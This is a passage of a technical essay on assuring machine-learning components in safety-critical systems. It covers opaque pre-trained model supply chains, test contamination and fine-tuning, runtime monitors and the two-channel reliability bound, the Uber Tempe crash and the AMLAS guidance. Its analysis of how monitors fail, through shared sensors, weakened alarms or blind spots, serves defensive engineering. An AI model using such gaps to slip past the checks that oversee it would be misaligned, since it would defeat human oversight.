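Formal proof does better here, for any outcome that engineers can describe. Katz and colleagues proved that, subject to the rounding problem and within the range of inputs they checked, no hidden function in the 42 ACAS Xu networks can produce "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The proof holds whether or not anyone understands the networks. Engineers can't prove something similar about the pedestrian detector, because they can't state "never ignore a pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

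### Requirements that follow the model

A reconstructed requirement may merely describe what the model already does, in which case the model could hardly fail it. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 of 36 networks violated Property 2, but their behaviour was later judged acceptable and took precedence over the property. The SMIRK developers settled on 93% accuracy partly because tests had shown that figure to be suitable for their system. One of the checks that Zheng and colleagues propose is agreement with observed behaviour, which would favour any draft that copies the system's faults.

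Property 8 shows that this need not happen. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network. The property could be used to judge the network because the table existed first. The human tolerances for frost and noise and a time limit calculated from braking distances have the same advantage.

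Requirements may still have to change after a test. Bennaceur and colleagues' method allows for this, since a failure sometimes shows that the requirement was unrealistic or badly worded. An assessor can then ask for new tests against the revised wording, and for a reason for the change that would make sense to someone who had never seen the model's results, such as evidence that the behaviour leads to no additional collisions. The published explanation for property 2 doesn't give such a reason. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, which explains the violations but doesn't show that they are safe.

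## What evidence is left when the training data are unavailable too?

Engineers can review training data in place of requirements only if they have access to the data, which many developers never get. These developers start from a model that another party has pre-trained for general use, and either download its weights or send it inputs through the supplier's interface. The manufacturer in the earlier example, which adapts a general vision model to find runways for its landing systems, might receive the weights and a page of description, but no images, labels or training records.

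A manufacturer that has the model's weights can still keep a fixed copy, examine its internal activity and try to prove properties of it. If the supplier provides just an interface, the manufacturer can observe only the model's outputs, and the supplier may change the model without telling anyone.

### How much developers know about the models they reuse

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed 2.9 million models in a 2026 snapshot. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their core functions. More than half (52.6%) used several models, and developers adapted a model far more often than they used it unchanged. Only 21.2% of projects documented these models anywhere outside the code, so an assessor may not be able to tell from a builder's records which models a system contains.

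Suppliers have become less open about training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. An intermediary that supplies a model to a manufacturer may know no more about the original data than the manufacturer does.

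Most models on the site name neither their data nor their origins. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 7.1% of 1.92 million models listed a training dataset and 29.6% named the model they were built from. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, looked only at the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that collects each model's documentation into a machine-readable inventory:

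| Information in the inventory | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| A description with real content | 211 | 0.2% |

The tool may miss facts written in ordinary prose, so the last figure in particular probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. But an entry under "training datasets" may be only a name, without showing which images the supplier removed or how it checked the labels.

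Most of these models are unrelated to safety, and an aviation supplier would presumably provide more under contract. But the figures describe the models a builder would normally choose from.

### Software of uncertain pedigree

Safety engineers faced a similar problem long before they used neural networks. The medical-device standard IEC 62304 has a category for such software, which LIMSWiki's *Software of unknown pedigree* summarises as generally available software not developed for a medical device, plus older software without adequate development records. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study of such software for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. It recommends an evidence profile for each component, consisting of test results, analysis of the product and its development, experience from earlier uses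 and any assessment by a trusted third party. Engineers then work out what would happen if the component failed, and add either defences or more evidence.

One example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on explosive dusts. It ran on Microsoft Windows and used a commercial version of the programming language Prolog. The target was at most one dangerous result in 1,000 consultations. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The developers could run statistical tests because they had written a formal specification of the calculations, from which a tool generated test data. They accepted Windows partly because a user would notice if it crashed or froze.

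The runway detector has neither advantage. Somebody has to label every test image, and the detector gives no sign when it reports the wrong position.

Testing the finished component and isolating it still work well. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome suggest separating the component from critical functions, restricting which of its features the system can use, and checking its results independently. These methods require no knowledge of the training data, but they do require a way to recognise a dangerous output.

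A model's supplier can provide only some of the records used to assess conventional software. When Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) assessed off-the-shelf software for a new safety application, they reviewed its operating history and design documents, examined the tools used to build it, analysed the code and ran stress tests. A model's supplier could provide the operating history and describe the tools, but it has no real equivalent of the design documents or readable code.

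Use history looks like the most promising evidence for a model with millions of downloads. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome give a formula for how reliable conventional software becomes as users report faults and the supplier repairs them. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and the supplier removes it after the first one. After a period of use t, the chance that it is still there is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). That is largest when λ = 1/t, and it then equals 1/(e × t). For software released with N faults, this gives:

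mean time to failure ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

Here e is about 2.718, and d is the number of failures that a fault causes before the supplier repairs it. With 10 faults, immediate repairs and a total of 1,000 years of use by all customers, the mean time to failure is at least 272 years. If an upgrade then adds five new faults, the guaranteed minimum after another year of use is about six and a half months.

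This formula fits a pre-trained model badly. Nobody can count the faults in a classifier that mislabels 1% of images, and retraining alters the whole network instead of removing one fault, so each retrained version resembles a major upgrade with no history. A fixed copy of the weights builds up a history, but without repairs it never becomes more reliable. The formula also depends on users reporting failures, and if a photo album puts a picture of a runway under "roads", its owner is unlikely to report it.

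Even a long, well-recorded operating history may come from the wrong setting. For example, years of sorting holiday photographs provide very little evidence that a component can find runways in fog. Bishop (2013), discussing software that engineers want to call "proven in use", warned that it is hard to show that two operating environments are the same, and that it is unclear whether anyone can claim anything if they differ.

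### Datasheets, model cards and public summaries

A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection method, intended use and licence. A good one would let the manufacturer check for obvious gaps, such as a lack of aerial images. The manufacturer would still need the examples themselves to check the labels or count combinations of conditions.

A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, measured performance and limitations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, although the cards varied greatly in quality. Across the whole site, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. Many cards omit evaluation results, which an assessor would look for first. *Cataloguing Hugging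 Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that only 5.55% of 5,027 models for software engineering tasks reported any.

A model card is useful for ruling a model out, for example if the supplier warns against using the model on aerial images. The card can't show that the model is suitable for the landing system, since the supplier wrote it without knowing about that system.

In the European Union, suppliers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. For each type of data, such as text or images, they choose one of three very broad size ranges. They do not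 have to give the exact mix of sources.

The Commission hopes that developers who build on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its data are. The landing-system manufacturer might learn from it that the supplier scraped a large photography site, but not how many images of runways at night the training data included. The summary is more useful to copyright holders, because they mainly want to know where the material came from.

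The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but suppliers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched thoroughly for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major supplier. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent suppliers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a supplier used a particular work, so even an enforced summary remains largely the supplier's own account.

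Transparency indices compare suppliers with each other. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions, since 55 were new and others became stricter. But some companies also withdrew information. For instance, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

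IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A manufacturer could reasonably expect more answers from IBM, but the score measures how much a company discloses. A fully documented dataset may still be unsuitable for runways.

### Checking what a supplier claims about its data

Any claim in a datasheet, card or summary could be wrong, accidentally or deliberately. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that could make such claims checkable. Most rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash.

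The AIBoMGen system records the datasets, software environment and hashes during training, then signs the record so that any later change can be detected. AICert uses secure hardware to generate a proof linking the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model, so nobody has to trust the supplier to have written the record honestly.

Such a record can establish that a particular model came from a particular file of data. An independent auditor could inspect the file in confidence, and the manufacturer could confirm from the hash that the auditor saw the right file. Without an auditor the hash is of little use, because it does not show whether the labels are right or the images include fog. The supplier has to set up the system before training starts, so it does not help with existing models. If training started from somebody else's model, the record covers only the last stage.

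### When the model has already seen the test

If the documents don't show whether the model is good enough, the manufacturer can test it. The usual calculation assumes that the test items are new to the model. A team that collected its own training data can easily ensure this. But a supplier that scraped much of the web may have trained the model on the test images, and the manufacturer cannot check.

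Suppose that the manufacturer tests a model on 10,000 public images of runways, and that half of them were in the supplier's training data:

| Test images | Number | Wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| New to the model | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 105 | 1.05% |

The manufacturer sees only the bottom row. From that row, the binomial calculation described earlier gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate with 95% confidence, but the model is wrong on 2% of new images. More test images from the same public source would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

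The manufacturer could correct for this if it knew c, the share of test images that the model had seen. In the worst case the model made no mistakes on those images, so its error on new images would be about the measured error divided by (1 − c). Here that gives 1.05% / 0.5, or 2.1%. If c were 90%, the error on new images could be ten times the measured error. But Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately discloses the overlap between its training and test data.

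The best remedy is to record new images after the supplier has finished training and keep them private. That restores the calculation, at least for the runways and conditions in the recordings. If the model runs behind the supplier's interface, though, the supplier receives every test image and might use it to train the next version. The manufacturer would then need either a contract that forbids this or new images for each version.

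Missing training data also affect the detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs at run time, which measure distance from the training data. The manufacturer can measure distance from its own test images instead. An alarm would then mean that the aircraft has left the conditions covered by the tests, but it would not show whether the model was trained on such conditions. For example, a snow-covered runway might trigger an alarm even if the supplier's data contain thousands of images of snow-covered runways.

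### What fine-tuning adds

Most builders fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means they train it further on examples of their own task. If the manufacturer fine-tunes on 10,000 labelled runway images and records the airport, weather and light for each, it regains some of the missing evidence. It can review those images for contradictions, tally the conditions they include and give an assessor the whole set.

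But much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour still comes from the supplier's data. One common method, which Yasmin and colleagues call head addition, attaches a new final layer to the model. If the manufacturer trains only that layer, everything the detector extracts from an image still depends on the original training. That training can contribute a great deal, as in the experiment by Göring and colleagues described earlier, where a network trained only on other images did far better on the target images than one with random weights.

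A fine-tuned model can inherit bad rules from the original model along with useful features. Suppose the original model learned to associate runways with grass on both sides. If all 10,000 fine-tuning images also show grass, a detector that relies on the grass does well on all of them, so fine-tuning does not penalize the rule. The detector may then fail at a desert airport, and even a complete record of the fine-tuning data would not show that the original model had learned this rule.

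Fine-tuning doesn't restore the mathematical guarantees either. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid only if the model's starting point does not depend on the examples used to calculate the bound. If the supplier had already trained on some of the manufacturer's images, that condition would fail and the manufacturer would not know. The bound could still look very good, because fine-tuning may not move the model far from its starting point.

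Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, object more generally to fine-tuning as a safety measure. They argue that company and government frameworks for advanced AI rely on weak evidence and on adjusting the model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer a separate, strongly assured monitor.

EU disclosure rules leave a similar gap. If a company modifies a general-purpose model enough to legally become the supplier of the result, the European Commission asks it to name the original model and summarise only the data used to modify it. The company's summary can therefore meet the legal requirements while covering only a tiny part of the data that shaped the model. This limit is fair to the company, which may know nothing about the rest of the data. The original supplier may not have published a summary yet either, because suppliers of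 models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to do so.

### What a builder could ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the supplier of a general model can't do the hazard analysis or write the safety requirements, because it doesn't know where the model will be used. Application developers have to do that work, and the two researchers ask which claims from suppliers would help them most. For the landing system, a reasonable minimum might be:

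- a fixed version, identified by a hash, with notice before any change
- the name of every earlier model it was built from, and the date on which data collection ended for each
- the approximate number of training images that show airports, and in what conditions
- the number of the manufacturer's test images that appear in the training data
- test results in enough detail to repeat, and failures that other customers have reported

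The supplier can provide the date and the count of matching images without publishing its data. The manufacturer can use the date to identify which of its recordings are certain to be new to the model, and could use the count to correct a contaminated score.

Suppliers still have reasons to refuse to disclose training data. The mix of data is a trade secret, which the European Commission accepted as a reason not to require its disclosure. Licences from publishers may be confidential. Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. As Jewitt and colleagues explain, American courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, and recent rulings have gone both ways. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

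The search for matching test images is especially awkward for suppliers, because a copyright holder could use the same service to find out whether they had trained on a particular book or photograph. An auditor who reported only the total number of matches would reduce that risk. A supplier that repackaged another company's model may be unable to answer because it never had the original data. A company with millions of ordinary users may also see little reason to take on extra work and liability for one manufacturer of landing systems.

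A fixed version is the easiest item on the list for a supplier to provide, and it discloses no confidential information. If a supplier refuses even that, the model in service may no longer be the one the manufacturer tested.

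## Can the rest of the system make up for an unassured component?

A manufacturer that knows little about a learned component still controls the rest of the system, and can add conventional software that monitors the component and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous. This can give strong assurance, but only if the conventional software can detect the danger without relying on another learned component.

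### Safe AI, or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assurance. From the dependability perspective, the assurance case relies little or not at all on the learned component. Engineers expect it to fail and design the rest of the system to prevent its failures from causing harm. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and argue for safe use.

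The dependability perspective avoids most of the hard questions about training data, such as whether the data are complete or what a supplier trained the model on. The monitor has requirements, a design and readable code, so engineers can assure it by ordinary means, and that evidence stays valid when somebody retrains the machine-learning component. Engineers also start from the harm the whole system could do and work out from that how rare its failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that work on trustworthiness often skips this step.

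The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that a monitor can stop a car but can't drive one. A car with a poor driving system and a perfect monitor would keep stopping, so the learned component has to be good enough for interventions to be rare. Some tasks also have no safe fallback, so the component's own output has to be right. Direct assurance has had some success. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover every input in a range, and representative testing can support a modest target such as missing at most 0.2% of stop signs.

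Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit. They place real systems on a spectrum, according to how much the assurance case relies on the learned parts. Their own designs stay near the dependability end but often use several layers, where one monitor may itself depend on machine learning and have a simpler, conventional monitor as a backup.

### Why a simple monitor is worth so much

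The mathematical argument for monitors grew out of work on Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the UK where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine a claim about the primary system's failures with a claim about the secondary system's faults.

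Let p_A be the probability that the complex primary fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple monitor is not fault-free. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if the primary and the monitor both fail on the same demand.
2. A fault-free monitor never fails, so the system can fail only if the monitor has a fault.
3. Assume the worst about a faulty monitor, which is that it fails every time the primary does.
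4. Whether the monitor has a fault is a fixed fact about it and doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the primary fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor is fault-free, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. By the 3/n rule, showing that the primary meets its 0.001 figure takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, while showing 0.0001 for the whole system by testing alone would take about 30,000.

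Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is not a valid way to estimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying gives one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently of each other on hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is one in 10,000.

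Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that the bound applies only in special cases, where the monitor is simple enough that it might have no faults. A second neural network doesn't qualify. If it is known to make mistakes, p_B (the probability that the monitor has faults) is 1, and the bound for the system is no better than the failure rate of the primary alone.

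### What the monitor has to get right

The claim that a monitor is fault-free has to cover its sensors and specification as well as its code. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in assurance testing invalidates the claim, and that engineers must then replace the monitor entirely.

The primary and the monitor may also share a weakness, such as a common sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that both channels are certain to fail:

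P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, borrowing from a limit that UK nuclear assessors use. With 0.001 for p_A and 0.01 for p_B, the bound is 0.00002. Half of that comes from C, so improving the monitor further could at most halve the bound. They leave open whether this is a good reason to doubt claims of extreme reliability or a weakness of their simplified method.

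The monitor also has to check the right safety property, and the primary's documents can be a poor guide to what that is. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control fuel transfer, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The selected computer gave correct commands, but one of its faults kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that unit's warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

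A monitor that checked whether each fuel computer was calculating the right commands would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties taken from the whole system's safety case, such as how much fuel is in the tanks that feed the engines.

### A drone in a box and a car in traffic

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this approach with an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace, called a geofence. Learned software can fly the aircraft in any way. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and if the aircraft gets too close to the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it back.

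Engineers can specify this monitor completely in numbers. For example, if the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and may need five seconds to turn back, the monitor must act at least 100 metres before the boundary. The monitor never has to interpret an image, but it depends on the assumption that nothing inside the fence can be harmed, and on a position signal whose errors may also affect the primary component.

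A self-driving car is much harder to monitor, because the checks depend on an accurate map of the car's surroundings. With such a map, conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre fairly easily by calculating braking distances and testing whether the car would leave enough room. Jha and colleagues cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules promoted by the driving-technology company Mobileye and meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, whatever other vehicles do. But if the car's perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the map, and a plan that would hit them passes every check.

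The monitor could build its own map from radar, without machine learning. Automatic emergency braking works roughly like this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could strongly assure such a system for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Such a system would leave many other dangers uncovered. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. One classification of accidents involving human drivers has 37 categories, and automated cars may add new ones.

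At the last second a car can only brake or swerve, but the monitor still has to detect each kind of danger in time and choose correctly between the two. The variety of accidents therefore matters more than some engineers claim when they point to the car's limited options.

### The Uber crash

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, mentioned earlier, was a Volvo converted for self-driving tests. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software interpreted her:

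| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
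| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Lidar measures distance with laser light. The predicted movement kept reverting to "stationary" because each new label erased her earlier positions.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene, but she had been watching a television show on her phone, and the software did not alert her when the delay began. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have been travelling at under 20 miles per hour.

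The Volvo also had a simple, separate monitor in its factory-fitted systems for avoiding pedestrians, but these were designed to switch off while Uber was testing its software.

Jha and colleagues, and Bloomfield and Rushby, blame the way the software combined sensor data, which gave priority to some sensors over others and to recent observations over older ones. The NTSB's table supports only part of this. The software switched from radar to lidar once, early on, and every later change of label came from lidar alone. Disagreement between sensors therefore mattered less than the fact that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. A fourth kind of sensor would not have helped if the software still did this. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

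### Using prediction errors to check the map

The prediction errors that Jha and colleagues want to measure, as mentioned earlier, are part of a larger design. It makes the car's map of its surroundings, which they call its model of the world, the main focus of assurance. The map carries over from moment to moment and the sensors correct it:

1. The software predicts each sensor's next report from the current map and measures the error.
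2. If the error is small, it adjusts the map slightly.
3. If the error is large, slower software with more general knowledge tries to explain it. It may decide to ignore a sensor for a while, correct the map, or move the car, for example out of dazzling sunlight.

The software can keep several hypotheses about what an object is and favor the one that best matches how the object moves. A bicycle usually moves along with the traffic, while a pedestrian usually moves across it. In Tempe, if the woman had been a bicycle, she would have been expected to stay in the next lane, so each observation of her moving sideways would have counted against that hypothesis.

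The design can also account for things the sensors can't detect. If a truck hides part of the road, the software can add a "ghost" vehicle in the hidden area, so that the car avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if a real vehicle were there.

The main weakness is that the map and the sensors can share an error. If the perception system can't detect red cars, the map contains none, the software predicts none and the sensors report none, so the prediction errors stay small until the car hits one. Jha and colleagues would look for such shared errors by driving a few million simulated miles and comparing the car's map with the simulator's. This would catch the failure to detect red cars if the simulator includes red cars and renders them realistically.

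They also argue that the slower software can only make the map more cautious, so its mistakes can't make the car less safe. One of their examples contradicts this. When a camera reports a bicycle on a motorway, the slower software uses the rule that bicycles are banned there to infer that the bicycle is a picture painted on a van. Usually that would be right, but a cyclist riding there illegally would be recorded in the map as a van, with a van's expected speed.

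The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. But the proposal gives the assessor a continuous measurement of how well the map matches the sensors, which the Uber software lacked.

### Several imperfect layers

Engineers can also give the car two perception systems, with different sensors, network designs and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby see little doubt that such combinations are generally more reliable than single systems. It is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular combination is, because some scenes are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt, for example, that any test set included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels, as happened with the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco.

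How the system combines the two sets of results also matters. Suppose each perception system misses 1% of obstacles and raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. If the car brakes when either system reports an obstacle, it misses between 0.01% of obstacles (if the failures are independent) and 1% (if they always coincide). It may also brake needlessly twice as often. If it brakes only when both systems agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses at least 1% of obstacles, and perhaps nearly 2%.

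Bloomfield and Rushby therefore don't rely on diversity for the final safety claim. They follow the design of nuclear plants, which back up the normal control system with two others. A limitation system keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and a shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, so the limitation system only has to make shutdowns rare.

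In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system that detects obstacles without trying to identify them. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main system recognizes a cardboard box in the road and plans to drive over it. A conventional emergency braking system, which can't tell a box from a boulder, would brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer would have detected an unidentified object earlier and changed lanes as a precaution.

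Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of these parts, including:

| Added to learned perception and control | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unassured |
| A conventional monitor that relies on the learned map | Not assurable |
| The same, with diverse perception systems feeding one map | Weakly assured |
| A conventional monitor with its own simple sensing | Assured, if its coverage and interventions are acceptable |
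| Diverse perception, a monitor on the map and a separate conventional backup | Assured, with fewer demands on the backup |

Every assured arrangement includes a conventional monitor that does not use the learned map. Everything else in the table reduces how often that monitor has to act, which makes the car more usable but doesn't protect against junctions or other dangers the monitor can't detect.

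### Narrowing the task

If one simple monitor can't cover every situation, engineers can build several, each for a very narrow operational design domain, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD. In city traffic, one monitor might use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, another might use cameras to look further ahead, interpret the images with conventional software, and reduce speed gently.

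Running all the monitors at once might cause too many false alarms, so the car needs a selector to recognise the current situation and activate the right monitor. The selector will probably need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough for direct assurance, and telling a highway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian. But a wrong choice could switch off the one monitor that would have worked, so the selector needs the same level of assurance as the monitors it controls.

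Engineers can often achieve more by changing the task itself. An autonomous shuttle bus sharing the road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but if the operator gives the bus its own fenced track, a simple monitor may be enough. The track applies the idea of a geofence to the vehicle's surroundings, and it requires money and land instead of engineering effort.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

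Protection can be most complete when somebody already knows the right output for every input. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, relied on this in the study of two simplified collision-avoidance systems mentioned earlier. One system advises pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend. The researchers put every entry of the original lookup tables that a network got wrong into a correction table, and they call the combination a safety net.

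In service, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest point in the original table. If that point is in the correction table, the software uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's. The final designs had these sizes, where one MiB is about a million bytes:

| | Turning system | Climbing system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
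| Internal layers of 100 units | 3 | 5 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals fit in a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a desktop workstation, each system gave advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on average, and pilots need new advice only about once a second. The safety argument doesn't depend on how good the networks are, because a worse network only needs a larger correction table.

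Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a full collision-avoidance table would need, but their simplified systems have far fewer points. A plain list of the right advice at every point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the climbing one. That is less than either safety net, and it needs no neural network. The safety-net approach may be worthwhile for the full systems, whose tables are too large for a flight computer, but Christensen and colleagues don't test it at that scale, and they acknowledge that a production version would be considerably larger.

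The guarantee doesn't apply between the table's points, and the gaps can be wide. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about 9 degrees apart on average, and the software rounds any direction in between to the nearest value. An earlier design came with a proof that its advice was right across whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

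Engineers can't build a safety net for the pedestrian detector, which has no such table.

### False alarms and crude interventions

Like a detector of unfamiliar inputs, a monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Littlewood and Rushby count the risk of needless interventions separately, because situations that need intervention may be very rare, while a false alarm can happen at any time. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second and a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours. The monitor makes 360 million checks between emergencies. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car will make 360 needless emergency stops for every necessary one.

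False alarms also lead engineers to weaken their monitors. Uber added its one-second delay to guard against false alarms, and Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's warning computer ignored the low-fuel signal for the same reason. An assessor should therefore examine the monitor and, just as carefully, the conditions under which the system delays or ignores it.

Even a correctly working monitor can do harm if it has no information about the main system's plan. Jha and colleagues describe a case in which a car moves over to give a cyclist more room and a simple lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist. The main system can avoid such conflicts by predicting what the monitor will do, but then it must sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid triggering the monitor.

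Monitors can be useful even if they cannot intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording violations of lesser rules, such as keeping one metre away from pedestrians. If one car breaks the rule unusually often, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, part of the safety case is probably wrong, and the operator can discover this before anyone is hurt.

### Tasks with no safe fallback

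When a monitor rejects a component's output, the system has to act without it. The geofenced drone can turn back and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft that has just touched down can do neither. If a monitor switches off the runway alignment network described earlier, the pilot or another system must steer at once, and the fog that obscured the camera's view may also prevent the pilot from seeing the centre line. In such cases engineers need a second, separately assured way of doing the task as well as a way of detecting failure.

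Some tasks also lack a clear test for failure. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as AI takes over more of a system, less conventional engineering is left to check it, and that for much office work it is hard to specify what a correct result would be. Code is one exception, because a conventional proof tool can check a program against a specification even when a language model wrote it and no conventional software could have. No such tool exists for a letter to a customer or a research summary. A second AI system may catch many of the mistakes in them, but because it certainly has faults too, it earns no credit under the two-channel bound.

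## What do regulators and standards accept in place of the missing evidence?

When conventional software can't guard a learned component, a regulator still has to decide whether to approve the component and on what evidence. Because developers have no readable design to submit, regulators and standards bodies mostly require new records of what the developers did control: how they chose the data, trained the model and tested it. These records give an assessor much more to examine than a bare dataset, but the assessor can't tell from them alone how often the component will fail.

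EASA argued early on that assurance should shift to the quality of the data and to the learning process and its verification. It thought the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on data the model had never seen (Aviation Today, 2021).

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the guide from which the SMIRK developers took their 93% figure, comes from the University of York. It divides the work into six stages. In each stage, engineers produce records and use them to fill in a template for one part of an assurance case:

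| Stage | Evidence produced |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them against stage 1 |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and the reasons for them; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking the data |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of development choices; internal test results |
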